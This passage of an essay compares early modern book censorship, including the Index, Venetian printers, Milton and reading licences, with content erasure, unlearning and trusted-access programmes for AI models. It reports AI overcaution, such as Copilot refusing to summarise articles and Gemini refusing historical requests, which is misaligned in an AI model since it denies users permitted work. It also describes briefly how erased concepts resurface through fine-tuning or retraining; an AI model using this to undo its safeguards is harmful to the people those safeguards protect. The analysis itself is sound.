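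The model also assumes that people could not read a censored book. Many Italian scholars could, with a licence or in a corrected copy, and a physician who could still use Fuchs on medicinal plants had lost little. Blasutto and de la Croix tested a version in which the Church enforced its bans imperfectly. Across this and their other checks, which changed the sample, the measure of output and the length of the periods, the gain from removing censorship ranged from 27 to 59 per cent. All these versions kept the model's basic design, so the range doesn't show what the gain would be in a different kind of model.

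Italian income per person also fell by about 20 per cent over the same period, and poorer people buy fewer books. In the model, however, keeping income steady would have raised the average log by only 12 per cent. Shorter lives during the plagues mattered even less, and lifespans had recovered by the last period, when output was lowest. But the model can compare only the causes it includes. If Italian universities declined for some other reason, such as bad management, the estimated effect of the Index could wrongly include part of that decline.

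As a further test, Blasutto and de la Croix applied the Italian model to Britain, assuming less initial knowledge and no censorship. It followed the British figures fairly closely, even though it had not been fitted to them. This is encouraging, but England also had censorship. A 1643 order of Parliament required books to be licensed before printing, and Milton wrote *Areopagitica* against it. The study makes a good case that censorship held Italian scholarship back, but a much weaker case for any particular estimate of how much.

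### Printers in Venice

Evidence from Venice needs fewer assumptions because some printers there were more exposed to the Index than others. Venice produced almost half of Europe's books in the sixteenth century. Its government drafted lists of banned books in 1549 and 1554 but withdrew both. The first list it enforced was the Roman Index of 1559.

*Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) studies 27 family firms that were in business both before 1540 and after 1575. Between 1520 and 1547, 18 of them printed at least one book that later appeared on an Index, though such books made up only about 3.5 per cent of these firms' output. The other nine printed none. The researchers compared how the two groups' output changed, assuming that the difference between them would have stayed the same without the Index.

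Before 1559, the exposed firms published 4.5 more new editions a year than the others. After 1559, the others averaged about 9 a year, so the exposed firms would have published about 13.5 if that gap had held. They published 6.6 fewer than that, a drop of 49 per cent. Leaving out every banned title hardly changed the result, so most of the missing books were ones that no Index had listed.

Half of the drop is not a real loss of books, because unexposed firms took over some of the business. Comino and colleagues compared the Venetian firms with 20 German and Swiss firms that the Index barely affected. Relative to those firms, each exposed Venetian firm lost about 3.1 editions a year and each unexposed one gained about 3.5. Across all the Venetian firms, that comes to 55 editions lost and 31 gained, a net loss of around 24 a year. New firms may have made up part of that loss, since more of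 them entered the trade after 1559.

The Index also affected what kinds of books firms published. Literature declined most, although it made up 37 per cent of these firms' banned titles and religious works made up 46 per cent. New editions in the average literary category fell from about ten a year before 1559 to about five afterwards, while other categories stayed level. Nearly all the difference between exposed and unexposed firms was in books in Italian and other spoken languages. In *Literature in the Hands of Censors. Gigliola Fragnito and the Lost Renaissance*, which discusses Fragnito's book on Italian literature under the censors, Braida also mentions genres that had difficulty emerging, including the novel.

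Printers had reason to be careful with literature. A theologian could usually recognise Protestant doctrine, but the rules of 1564 banned "lascivious" books without defining them, so a printer could not know which love poems would count. A wrong guess could lose him far more than a fine. The heaviest fines in Venetian law were 50 to 100 ducats, but the printer Giustiniani, according to his son, lost 24,000 when the authorities burned the Talmud in 1553. Authors may also have avoided firms with a bad reputation. Comino and colleagues find signs of all these effects but cannot separate them. They also found that firms with many banned books suffered no more than firms with a few, as one would expect if printers were reacting more to risk and reputation than to the loss of particular titles.

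Their study also has weaknesses. A large firm is more likely than a small one to have printed at least one banned book, so some of the decline may be what usually happens to market leaders. The two groups followed similar paths until 1559, which makes this less likely. The catalogue includes only editions with a surviving copy, and banned books may have survived less often. That cannot explain much of the decline, which was almost as large among books that nobody had banned.

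### Fewer banned books and more migrants

The Church would not have considered all of this a loss. It wanted people to stop printing certain authors, and to a large extent they did. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) matched the indexes with a catalogue of books printed across Europe and compared listed authors with unlisted ones before and after each index appeared. Before the Paris index of 1544, the average listed author had a 2.3 per cent chance of being in print in any given city within 500 kilometres of Paris in a given decade. The index reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds.

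Other indexes had less effect. The effect was small in Spain and Portugal, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had been pursuing authors and printers for decades before it issued a list. The Roman Index of 1559 made listed authors somewhat less likely to be printed at all, but had no clear effect on the number of editions. Compliance was generally stronger near the city that issued an index and in areas with many places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues use as a rough sign of local piety.

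Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert also studied migration among 3,670 notable people born before 1650, taken from a German biographical dictionary. They counted anyone who died outside their town of birth as a migrant. Towns that printed more books attracted more of these migrants, and the connection was about twice as strong for books by listed authors as for other books. In *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), a summary for general readers, they write that censorship "encouraged creative people to move" to places that resisted it.

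The figures support a more modest claim. The extra pull of banned books was only weakly significant across all 1,240 towns, somewhat clearer in the larger ones, and absent in Protestant towns alone. The cause could also run the other way, since a controversial scholar who settled in a town would give its printers banned work to print. And almost four fifths of the people in the sample moved at some point, so most probably had other reasons, such as a job at a court or a university.

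### When the cost is worth paying

The filter in the first example loses about ten innocent items for every target it removes, so it is worth running if removing one target prevents more than ten times the harm of losing one innocent item. It clearly isn't worth running to remove pages with a swear word, but it is worth running to remove pictures of a child being abused, and losing even a thousand innocent items per picture might still be acceptable.

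Some removals from models are of this kind. A model that cannot make sexual pictures of a real person prevents a harm to her that no apology or deletion can undo. Withholding the details of a biological weapon could in principle save thousands of lives, and *Deep Ignorance* found no overall loss on general tests from removing them. Removal can do little damage when the subject is narrow and few people have a legitimate use for it. But its benefit depends on how much harm it prevents, which is very little if the same information is on the first page of a web search.

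Slow effects make this calculation less certain because they affect things nobody has made yet. No study yet appears to measure a slow effect of erasing content from models. The experiments described so far test a model soon after an edit. They don't follow the illustrators, students or programmers who use it to see whether these users change what they work on.

The work on Venice suggests how to do such a study. When a company removes a subject from a widely used model, researchers could compare people who had often used the model for that subject with people who had used it for other things. They would need to follow both groups for a year or more and count what each published. If medical illustrators produced fewer pictures of the body after a nudity filter, while architects' output stayed the same, the filter would be the likely reason. The researchers would also have to check, as Comino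 and colleagues did, whether other people had taken over the work.

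## Whether lessons about books apply to models

The record of expurgation is a useful warning to developers only if erasing content from a model is like striking lines from a book in the ways that matter. The argument from history runs as follows:

1. Expurgation tended to overreach, to spread to copies nobody had aimed it at, to leak, and to cost more than its authors intended.
2. It did so for identifiable causes.
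3. The same causes are present when developers erase content from models.
4. Erasure will therefore tend to do the same.

Most of the causes were ordinary. Censors with too many books and too little time judged them by names and single words. Printers copied whichever text was easiest to get. Censors could never reach every copy, and readers could work out a missing idea from what was left. Writers and publishers avoided subjects that might get them punished.

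The first three lessons have clear counterparts in AI. Developers use classifiers to sort more pages than anyone could read, and they reuse one another's lists, data and models. Leaks can happen without an attacker, as when ordinary fine-tuning brings back an erased concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes this weakness from earlier attacks, which required someone to plant harmful training data. Fear of punishment is harder to find among people who use AI models, so the claim about long-term harm has the weakest support.

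### Milton on licensing

John Milton made a large part of this argument in *Areopagitica* (1644), in which he asked Parliament to reconsider an order it had passed the year before. The order banned printing any book that a licenser had not approved, and it allowed officers to break down doors in search of unlicensed presses.

After tracing book licensing to the Inquisition, Milton argued that a licenser ought to be unusually learned and judicious, but that such a person would hate reading huge manuscripts in bad handwriting all day. He had heard that the current licensers were already tired of the job, and he expected their successors to be "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". The Padua professors who avoided correcting medical books showed the same reluctance. This objection is weaker for software because a classifier doesn't get bored, though people still have to label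 the examples it learns from. Milton also objected that even a good licenser has orders to pass only what most people already accept. That applies better to software, since a classifier trained on typical judgments may well reject unusual pages too.

Milton also thought licensing could not work. He compared it to penning in crows by shutting the park gate. People learn bad behaviour in many ways without books, so a government that wanted to improve morals by regulating printing would have to regulate every other pastime too. Books that were partly good and partly bad would need more officials to expurgate them. He asked whether the Inquisition's efforts had made Italy and Spain any more honest or chaste. He also argued that bans could raise a book's standing, quoting Francis Bacon's remark that people take a forbidden writing for "a certain spark of truth".

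Milton argued last that licensing harms learning. Scholars he had met abroad complained to him about the servile state of learning in their countries. If a licenser strikes one bold sentence from a dead author's book, all later readers lose it. Milton also believed that people need to argue to understand what they believe. He called someone who holds a true opinion only because his pastor told him to "a heretic in the truth".

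Dobranski points out in *Principle and Politics* that Milton did not oppose all censorship. Milton was willing to keep a rule that printers register their names and to have "mischievous and libelous" books burned after publication, and he would not tolerate Catholicism at all. His main objection was to licensing, in which officials judged a work before the public could read it. This objection is awkward for developers, because filtering data before training, the most durable kind of removal tested so far, is also the closest to licensing. The likeness is incomplete, however, because anyone can still read the filtered pages on the web.

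### Who has compared censorship with AI

Few authors have made this comparison for AI in any detail. In *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, De Bie (2026) draws on Milton to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce "systemic risks". De Bie, a professor of AI at Ghent University, thinks the term is vague enough to let officials steer what the public hears. He would rather break up monopolies and give developers more freedom within existing law. His university's study of nineteen models in six languages found ideological differences even among Western models, so a competitive market might offer real variety. But the Act is a much looser control than the licensing Milton attacked, because it does not require an official to approve each model before release.

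*Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares the trial of Galileo with content moderation by technology companies. It finds centralised gatekeeping, appeals to high principle and exclusion of marginal voices in both. The differences it names are speed, worldwide scale, and a gap between how much people rely on AI and how much they trust it. The similarities are so broad that they would also hold for many newspapers and universities, so they do little to show that erasing content from models will fail in the ways expurgation did.

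*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) begins with Microsoft's Copilot refusing to summarise an article and a report about AI in the war in Gaza. El Touny treats this refusal as the latest case in a long history of censorship. That history is unreliable in places, and dates the Index of Prohibited Books about 1,100 years too early. The paper then reports a more useful test, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised the material that Copilot had refused.

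These three works mainly cover blocked output and the regulation of companies, and barely cover single passages or edited weights. A detailed case against the comparison is even harder to find. The closest is a general warning from the lawyer Eric Barendt that "censorship" loses its meaning if people use it for every practice that makes communication harder for someone. De Baets (2012) cites him in *The Dark Side of Historical Writing* when defining the term for a worldwide survey of the censorship of history since 1945.

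### Removals that nobody remembers

The first premise depends on cases that left evidence, and a removal that worked completely may have left none. De Baets writes that "the less visible the censorship, the more effective it is", and adds that dictatorships censor more than democracies but produce less information about it. Censors' own files usually become public only if a censor flees with them, as Strzyżewski did, or if the regime falls too quickly to destroy them. Failed attempts at removal also make good stories. Only one copy survives of the Dutch translation of Luther that an Antwerp printer issued in 1528, and if it had burned, historians might not know the edition had existed.

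Historians can sometimes estimate what has disappeared. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they have not seen. They listed 799 medieval tales of chivalry and heroism in six languages, of which 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. The method estimates the number that survive in none:

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

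Here f₁ is the number of works with one surviving copy and f₂ the number with two. If many works survive in one copy and few in two, many others have probably been lost entirely. The estimate implies that nearly a third of the tales are gone, and the true share could be higher because the method gives a minimum. A similar count of forbidden books could estimate how many have vanished, but it could not distinguish books lost to censors from those lost to fire, damp or bookbinders who cut up old parchment.

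No method can count books that nobody wrote. In Reactor's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* (2024), the historian Ada Palmer argues that prevention is the only way to remove something completely, and that all the major censoring regimes put more effort into encouraging self-censorship than into destroying books. If the Inquisition had wanted only to silence Galileo, she writes, it could have had him killed. She thinks his trial was meant to frighten others, such as Descartes, who withdrew a book he was about to publish and made it more orthodox. Palmer also says in Fix The News' *The Long History of AI* that the Inquisition knew it could never destroy every copy of a printed book.

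Correcting for the missing cases would change each part of the premise differently. Leaks would look less common, because the missing cases are the ones that did not leak. The damage would look greater, because losing a whole book is worse than having a sentence crossed out but still legible. Overreach could look more or less common, because people retell absurd cuts but never hear about many others.

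Some of the evidence relies less on memorable stories. Gingerich's census of Copernicus's book covered every copy he could find, and the American library study found that most banned books gained no measurable readership. They support the claim that removals usually leave copies behind, but not the popular belief that bans usually backfire.

Experiments on models mostly avoid this problem. Researchers can choose a concept, erase it, try to recover it and publish the result whether or not they succeed. Developers can therefore test directly for leaks and immediate damage, so they have little need for the analogy there. History is more useful for questions that are hard to test in a laboratory, such as how people use a list ten years after someone else wrote it.

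### Where models differ from books

Erasing content from a model usually leaves the original works available. If Copilot won't summarise an article, the reader can open the article or ask another chatbot. This strengthens the lesson about leaks but weakens the one about what readers lose, since most lose little more than some convenience. The difference from books matters less to someone whose employer allows only Copilot, a case El Touny raises, and it nearly disappears where a government also blocks the original.

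Damage is usually easier to see in a book than in a model. The expurgated volumes that the historian Madeline McMahon describes have inked-out faces and letters reshaped until they mean nothing, whereas an edited model looks the same as before. Specialists can find traces of erased content with tests like the one in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), which works backwards from a picture of an erased subject to the random noise that would produce it. The test showed that such pictures were still plausible outputs for the edited models. An ordinary user of a hosted service cannot run it. Training data are no easier to inspect. According to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025), most companies with proprietary models filter their data by their own policies, often without disclosing the criteria.

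Hidden removal strengthens the lesson about overreach, because nobody can correct a mistake they haven't noticed. But it may weaken the lesson about self-censorship. Palmer points out in the Reactor essay that crossing out passages took a Latin-reading inquisitor hours, while burning the book would have taken seconds. She concludes that the Inquisition wanted readers to see the black lines and remember who was in charge. Most developers would rather users didn't think about removal, and people are unlikely to censor themselves for fear of a filter they don't know exists.

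A company can also change a hosted model for every user on the same day. Rome took four years to announce its corrections to Copernicus's book, and most owners outside Italy ignored them. A company's bad decision therefore spreads further and faster than any expurgatory index did, but the company can also reverse it quickly. TIME's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* notes that Google apologised after its Gemini chatbot refused to draw white people, even when users asked for historical figures. That mistake was obvious, and people with large audiences complained. Because of this central control, the lesson from books applies more strongly to errors that are hard to see than to obvious ones, for which it is weakened.

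The greatest difference between books and models is that a model makes new material. A censor in 1600 dealt with sentences that already existed, whereas a model can produce a new indecent picture of its user's neighbour. When the harm lies in making something, it doesn't matter that older works survive elsewhere, and the history of expurgation offers little reason to leave the ability in place. But the same difference makes removal harder than it was for a censor, who could find the passage on the page. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* compares generative models to the personal computer and the internet, which are also useful because people can do things with them that their inventors never planned. A developer trying to prevent an output therefore has to anticipate many ways of producing it.

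Finally, a company that removes content from its model does not punish customers for seeking it. Imperial China executed some authors and publishers of banned books, along with members of their families. Research by Bai and colleagues, excerpted in Naked Capitalism (2025), suggests that these punishments frightened many people even though most bans led to no punishment. When a chatbot refuses a prompt, the user will normally just try again. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the lesson about long-term harm applies to models.

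The line between company and state censorship is not always clear, though. During a panic about comic books in 1954, the First Amendment prevented Congress from censoring them, so politicians pressured publishers into setting up the supposedly voluntary Comics Code Authority. Most shops then refused to stock comics without its approval, and some publishers went bankrupt. Palmer uses the case to argue that historians should not study state and private censorship separately. That may go too far as a general rule, but the case is a good reason to ask, when a company removes something, who wanted it removed.

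### Four ways to describe an erasure

People can call erasure censorship without thinking the developers have bad motives. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asks who decides what counts as harmful, and with what mandate. A few companies now make that decision for hundreds of millions of people who did not choose them and often cannot find out what they decided. Filters may also hide views that many people consider legitimate. This complaint is serious when the subject is political. But Barendt's objection rules out calling every erasure censorship, because the word would then also cover a model's refusal to make a fake nude of someone's colleague.

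Engineers are more likely to call this filtering product safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes classifiers that check whether a system's input and output text complies with the application's policies, and proposes a standard template for documenting them. On this view, a homework helper for children and a tool for surgeons need different filters, just as a toy and a scalpel need different safety standards, and the choice has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. But companies can call almost anything unsafe. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* mentions a "Safety Scorer" that removed political propaganda from web pages along with violence and pornography, and deciding what counts as propaganda is a political judgment.

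Robin Vose's history of the Index supports a third description, erasure as editorial choice. According to Theo Hobson's review in the Catholic Herald, Vose thinks some form of censorship is more or less inevitable. A library cannot buy every book and a journal cannot print every article, so both in a sense censor what they leave out. Developers likewise have to choose their training data. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) could support this position in American law. It argues that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, even when they are disturbing. If that is right, a company can presumably decide what its model will not generate, and a government has to meet a demanding legal standard to make that decision for it.

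Hobson objects that Vose avoids explaining why most Protestant cultures came to value free expression above orthodoxy. Selection may be unavoidable, but societies can choose how much selection happens and who does it. A library that declines to buy a novel leaves other people's copies alone, and its catalogue shows readers what it holds. A developer that compares itself to a library should be willing to publish something like a catalogue.

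The fourth description is protection of the people depicted. A woman who posted holiday photographs never agreed to let strangers generate sexual pictures of her. Indecent books were usually expurgated on the grounds that they corrupted readers, but her objection does not depend on whether the pictures corrupt viewers. Such objections are strongest for private people and for images that viewers might take for real, and much weaker for a politician who dislikes a caricature.

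### Five hard cases

De Baets uses a legal test to distinguish censorship from acceptable limits on expression. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. He applies the test to a school textbook that the Indian government withdrew in 2012 over a 1949 cartoon, which members of parliament thought demeaned the Dalit leader Bhimrao Ambedkar. Ambedkar had never sued, and the textbook gave pupils enough background to understand the cartoon. De Baets concluded that none of the permitted reasons applied. The covenant binds governments and not companies, but its test is useful for judging restrictions by either.

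Sexual images of children pass the test easily. Almost every country bans them, and they harm the children they show, including real children whose faces appear in fake pictures. Some users will get around a removal, but stopping most of them still prevents most of the harm. The warning about overreach does apply. A model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images, and hash lists cover only known pictures. To prevent this, a developer may have to remove legal pornography as well, and the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 also removed many ordinary pictures of people. That loss is probably justified, but the developer should still measure it.

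The case for erasing a living artist's style is much weaker. Copyright generally protects particular pictures, not a manner of painting, so the artist has no clear legal right to the removal. Styles also overlap, so removing everything that looks like Greg Rutkowski's work would affect other fantasy illustrators, including some who influenced him. Anyone with a few of his pictures could also put the style back into an open-weight model. His complaint is still reasonable, because people were typing his name to get pictures that competed with his own. A hosted service can deal with most of that by ignoring his name in prompts. This barely limits other users, who can still describe the lighting and subjects they want.

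Milton trusted truth to defeat falsehood in open debate. His argument is least convincing for working instructions for making a pathogen, which are dangerous because they are true. The history of leaks is relevant here mainly to the choice of method. One surviving copy of a condemned sermon did the Church little harm, but one person with the right instructions could kill thousands. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to leave the material out before training, if it is rare enough for that to help. De Baets's condition of necessity limits how much they should remove. Leaving out what any undergraduate textbook explains would hardly delay an attacker and would make the model less useful to vaccine developers.

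The lessons from books apply almost unchanged to slurs in a historical novel. In 2011 an American publisher issued an edition of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* that replaced the book's most notorious racial slur with "slave". Its editor wanted to help teachers who would otherwise have avoided the novel, and readers could easily buy the original. A model that made the same change without mentioning it would give a student a false quotation. An open refusal is better, though it can still obstruct serious work. Times Higher Education's *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* reports that Gemini Advanced stopped halfway through digitising a Nazi document and responded that it could not complete the task, so the historian using it knew that the transcription was unfinished. Quoting Twain accurately is a separate ability from writing new racist abuse, which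 a company need not allow.

The historical case against removing content is strongest when the content describes a political massacre. Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands, when they crushed the Tiananmen protests in Beijing in 1989. A government would struggle to show that silence about the killings is necessary to protect public order nearly four decades later. The usual reassurance that readers can look elsewhere also fails, because the Chinese government blocks or censors the other sources.

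*R1dacted* separates "global" censorship, in which DeepSeek's R1 and comparison models such as OpenAI's o1 and Llama all refuse a subject, from "local" censorship, in which only R1 refuses. A local refusal is a good reason to suspect a political motive. A global refusal is weaker evidence that the motive isn't political, because companies copy one another and opposed authorities can ban the same work, as Dutch Protestant authorities and the Catholic Church did with Spinoza's *Theological-Political Treatise*. A model can also leave material out without refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for these omissions by comparing the reasoning that DeepSeek's model writes with its final answer, which outsiders can do only if they can see the reasoning.

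In this case, it is good that suppressed content can be recovered. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and released the new weights for anyone to download. Perplexity could do this because R1's developer had already released the model's weights. Rutkowski's admirers could restore his style for the same reason.

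## Exceptions, records and appeals

Even a well-justified removal will sometimes block someone with a legitimate need. A toxicologist may need a chatbot to explain a poison that it should not explain to strangers, and a security engineer may need working attack code to test her own company's network. The Catholic Church had the same problem with banned books and dealt with it by issuing reading licences.

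### Who got a reading licence

Some physicians were counting on exceptions before the first Roman Index came out. In October 1558 Ippolito Salviani, personal physician to Pope Paul IV, told the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi that Conrad Gessner's book on fish would soon reach Italy, and that nobody could read it without the inquisitors' permission. But he wrote, "I know that they will give me a license."

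Aldrovandi, who taught in Bologna, had to work harder for a licence. Marcus writes that he applied early in 1559 through his Jesuit confessor and named as guarantor a brother who represented his own religious order in Rome. The result is unknown, but by April a friend was consoling him over the burning of part of his library. He received licences in 1566 and 1595–96. In 1603 the inquisitor of Bologna wrote in Aldrovandi's copy of an encyclopedia by Theodor Zwinger that he had special permission to read it at one villa.

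According to Marcus, physicians supported these requests with their usual argument that the books were useful to a Christian society. They could also cite Galen, who thought that studying the body led to better theology. An official could accept these arguments without admitting that the Church had been wrong to ban anyone, which probably made the requests easier to grant.

Marcus examined nearly 6,000 requests for licences, about a tenth of them connected with physicians. Girolamo Cardano, an Italian physician and mathematician who had published a horoscope of Jesus, was among the most requested authors. Craig Martin, reviewing Marcus, notes that Cardano was requested even more often than Paracelsus, the pioneer of chemical medicine, though the Church also granted many permissions for Paracelsus and his followers. Physicians also asked for banned histories and works of philosophy, so they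 took a broad view of what was useful to a doctor.

Licensed readers normally had to correct their own copies, so the people who had objected to losing the books did some of the Church's expurgation.

*Banned books* (Marcus, 2016) describes the licensed readers as an "extensive population", but they came from a narrow part of society. Martin says licences went largely to the powerful and to professionals in good standing with the Church. Banned religious books stayed off limits. University-trained physicians provided only part of the medical care of the time, and a healer without a degree or any Latin would have had little to put in a licence application.

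### Trusted access to AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI now block many requests about hacking and dangerous biology, but relax the blocks for users they have checked. In 2025 Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand and exempting them from certain output filters. By late 2026 both companies had formal programmes with several levels.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three kinds of access since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Individuals with a paid account can apply using government photo identification, and the company aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on computer systems to find their weaknesses, and only organisations can apply. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm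 with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target response time. At every access level, it still prohibits extortion, election interference and attacks meant to knock a service offline. It also normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

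OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak Red is for approved businesses. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, refuse fewer security requests only for Red users, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets the same safeguards on them as the general public.

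OpenAI's biology programmes are narrower still. Only organisations can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They must show that the research fits their institution's mission, name someone to oversee access, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the conditions for a separate family of models with stronger biological abilities. Laboratories at US universities can apply for these models through a special academic plan, but other organisations, such as a laboratory at a Polish university, first need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI.

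| Programme | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Roman reading licence | Individuals, usually with standing or a profession | Named books, usually corrected by the reader |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive security work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 users, US government involved in review |
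| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval for the most specialised model |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | Research described in the application |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university laboratories | Internal research by approved staff |

### Whether these programmes favour the well connected

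Salviani was sure of his licence because he was the pope's doctor. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic openly rewards such connections, and OpenAI states that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic also publishes the evidence it wants, so people with the right certificates can prepare an application without knowing anyone, which is an improvement on needing a relative in Rome.

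The programmes favour established organisations. A large bank already has background checks, managed devices and a compliance department, while a two-person charity would have to create them. Customers also take on legal risk. The English terms attached to OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian version of its application form, make most customers pay third parties' losses if someone uses their access in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers, though companies naturally mention their most famous customers when announcing a product.

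This preference is better justified now than it was in 1559. Someone who stole a researcher's password could use her access to attack a hospital, so it matters whether she protects her password. Reading Cardano posed no such risk to others. But security rules don't explain why a US university laboratory has a route to access that a Polish one lacks. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Researchers without an institution behind them will face the most friction, as healers without degrees probably did.

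### What a regulator can order

Exceptions are for people whom a removal blocks by mistake. A regulator may instead complain that a company has not removed something it should have. Bogen and colleagues argued in December 2024 that "machine unlearning", the usual research term for making a trained model forget, covers both removing training data and suppressing outputs, and that neither necessarily achieves a law's purpose.

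Removing data may not change the output. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some were personal photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. A court might find that drawing too similar to Disney's, even though the developers used none of Disney's own unlicensed pictures.

Suppressing output may not remove any data. If a company filters a woman's phone number out of a chatbot's answers, the number can remain in the training data and the weights. The filter may also need its own copy of the number to recognise it. Filtering might satisfy her if she was worried about strangers calling, but not if she objected to the company having the number at all.

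A company could do both and still break the law. Copyright cases can depend on whether a picture is a parody or competes with the original, and a filter usually has no information about how someone will use the picture. In a privacy case, a model trained without any of a person's records might still infer her illness from similar people's records and a few details in the prompt.

Different laws also call for different remedies. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in EU countries, but not worldwide. The web pages themselves could stay online, so suppressing the results was enough. An order about data collected without consent might instead require a company to delete the data and retrain the model.

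Regulators need different checks for removal and suppression orders. An inspector needs the training records to check that a company removed a document before training, because she cannot tell from a model's answers where it learned something. She can check suppression by running prompts and counting failures. Bogen and colleagues advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as "reasonable best efforts" in each field, and to ask whether a developer took those steps instead of demanding perfect results. This is sensible, but it makes records more important, because a company without them cannot show what it did.

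### What counts as forgetting

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want a stricter vocabulary. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of an exact set of training data, and would judge it by comparison with a model retrained without those data:

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the edited model and Θ_R is the retrained one. Training involves chance, so L is the probability distribution over the models each procedure could produce. Dist measures how far apart the two distributions are, and τ is the largest distance allowed.

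One common version of the test allows the probability of any result to differ between the edited and retrained models by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. If the retrained model would give a certain phone number 2 per cent of the time, the edited model must give it between about 1.8 and 2.2 per cent of the time. A model that always refuses would fail, because it would never give the number.

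Someone who just wants the number hidden will find that absurd. Yoon and colleagues reply that hiding it is a legitimate but separate aim. A retrained model could still learn the number from other documents, so a regulator who wants it hidden should order suppression and test for that.

The distinction matters most when a model has learned a general skill. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. After a complaint, the model stops reproducing the solutions, but it is still better at mathematics than it would have been without them. Under the strict definition, it should lose that improvement too, and only testing it on new problems can show whether it has.

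Many published tests cannot show whether a particular document still influences a model. Yoon and colleagues point out that TOFU, a well-known test of forgetting, was designed to compare an edited model with a retrained one, but several later papers left out the retrained model and counted wrong answers and refusals as success. Another test, WMDP, measures whether a model does worse on questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks. A low score is good for safety, but it doesn't establish that any particular document has lost its influence.

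Nobody can afford to retrain a leading model for every complaint. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute for a retrained model, such as a version saved before the disputed data went in, and stating how it differs from true retraining. An outside auditor may have neither a retrained model nor a substitute. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides checks into those on a model's behaviour and those on its weights, and a member of the public can usually attempt only the first. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a recent review of statistical theory, the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood". Regulators should therefore be wary of any certificate that content has been erased from a model.

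### Rules on documenting removals

The EU has the most detailed rules on documentation. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical records of how they prepared their training data, including how they cleaned and filtered it. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code includes a form for describing how they processed the data and any methods they used to detect unsuitable sources, such as those containing child abuse images. The EU's AI Office can ask to see the form. The public gets a shorter summary that describes in general terms how the developer removed illegal content.

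For the most capable models, the code also requires developers to send the AI Office a report on risks and safety measures. These measures can include filtering data, training a model to refuse and allowing access only to vetted users. But a developer can follow the code without publishing which subjects it removed or how much harmless material it lost.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 encouraged privacy-protecting techniques, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, links the order to the need for unlearning. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. The summary is close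 to a public record of filtering, although a developer might try to satisfy the law with a vague sentence.

Britain has no equivalent duty for models. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on how developers use copyright works and whether developers should disclose more, but did not itself require disclosure.

All these rules cover filtering before training better than later edits. A developer who erases an artist's style from a finished model has not changed the training data, so a summary of that data need not mention the erasure.

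### A named authority

When a Spanish censor signed and dated a corrected book, its owner knew whom to ask about the corrections. Rome was less orderly, and competing offices there delayed the official corrections for years. When the name David Mayer was blocked in 2024, OpenAI was less specific than the Spanish censors and blamed "one of our tools."

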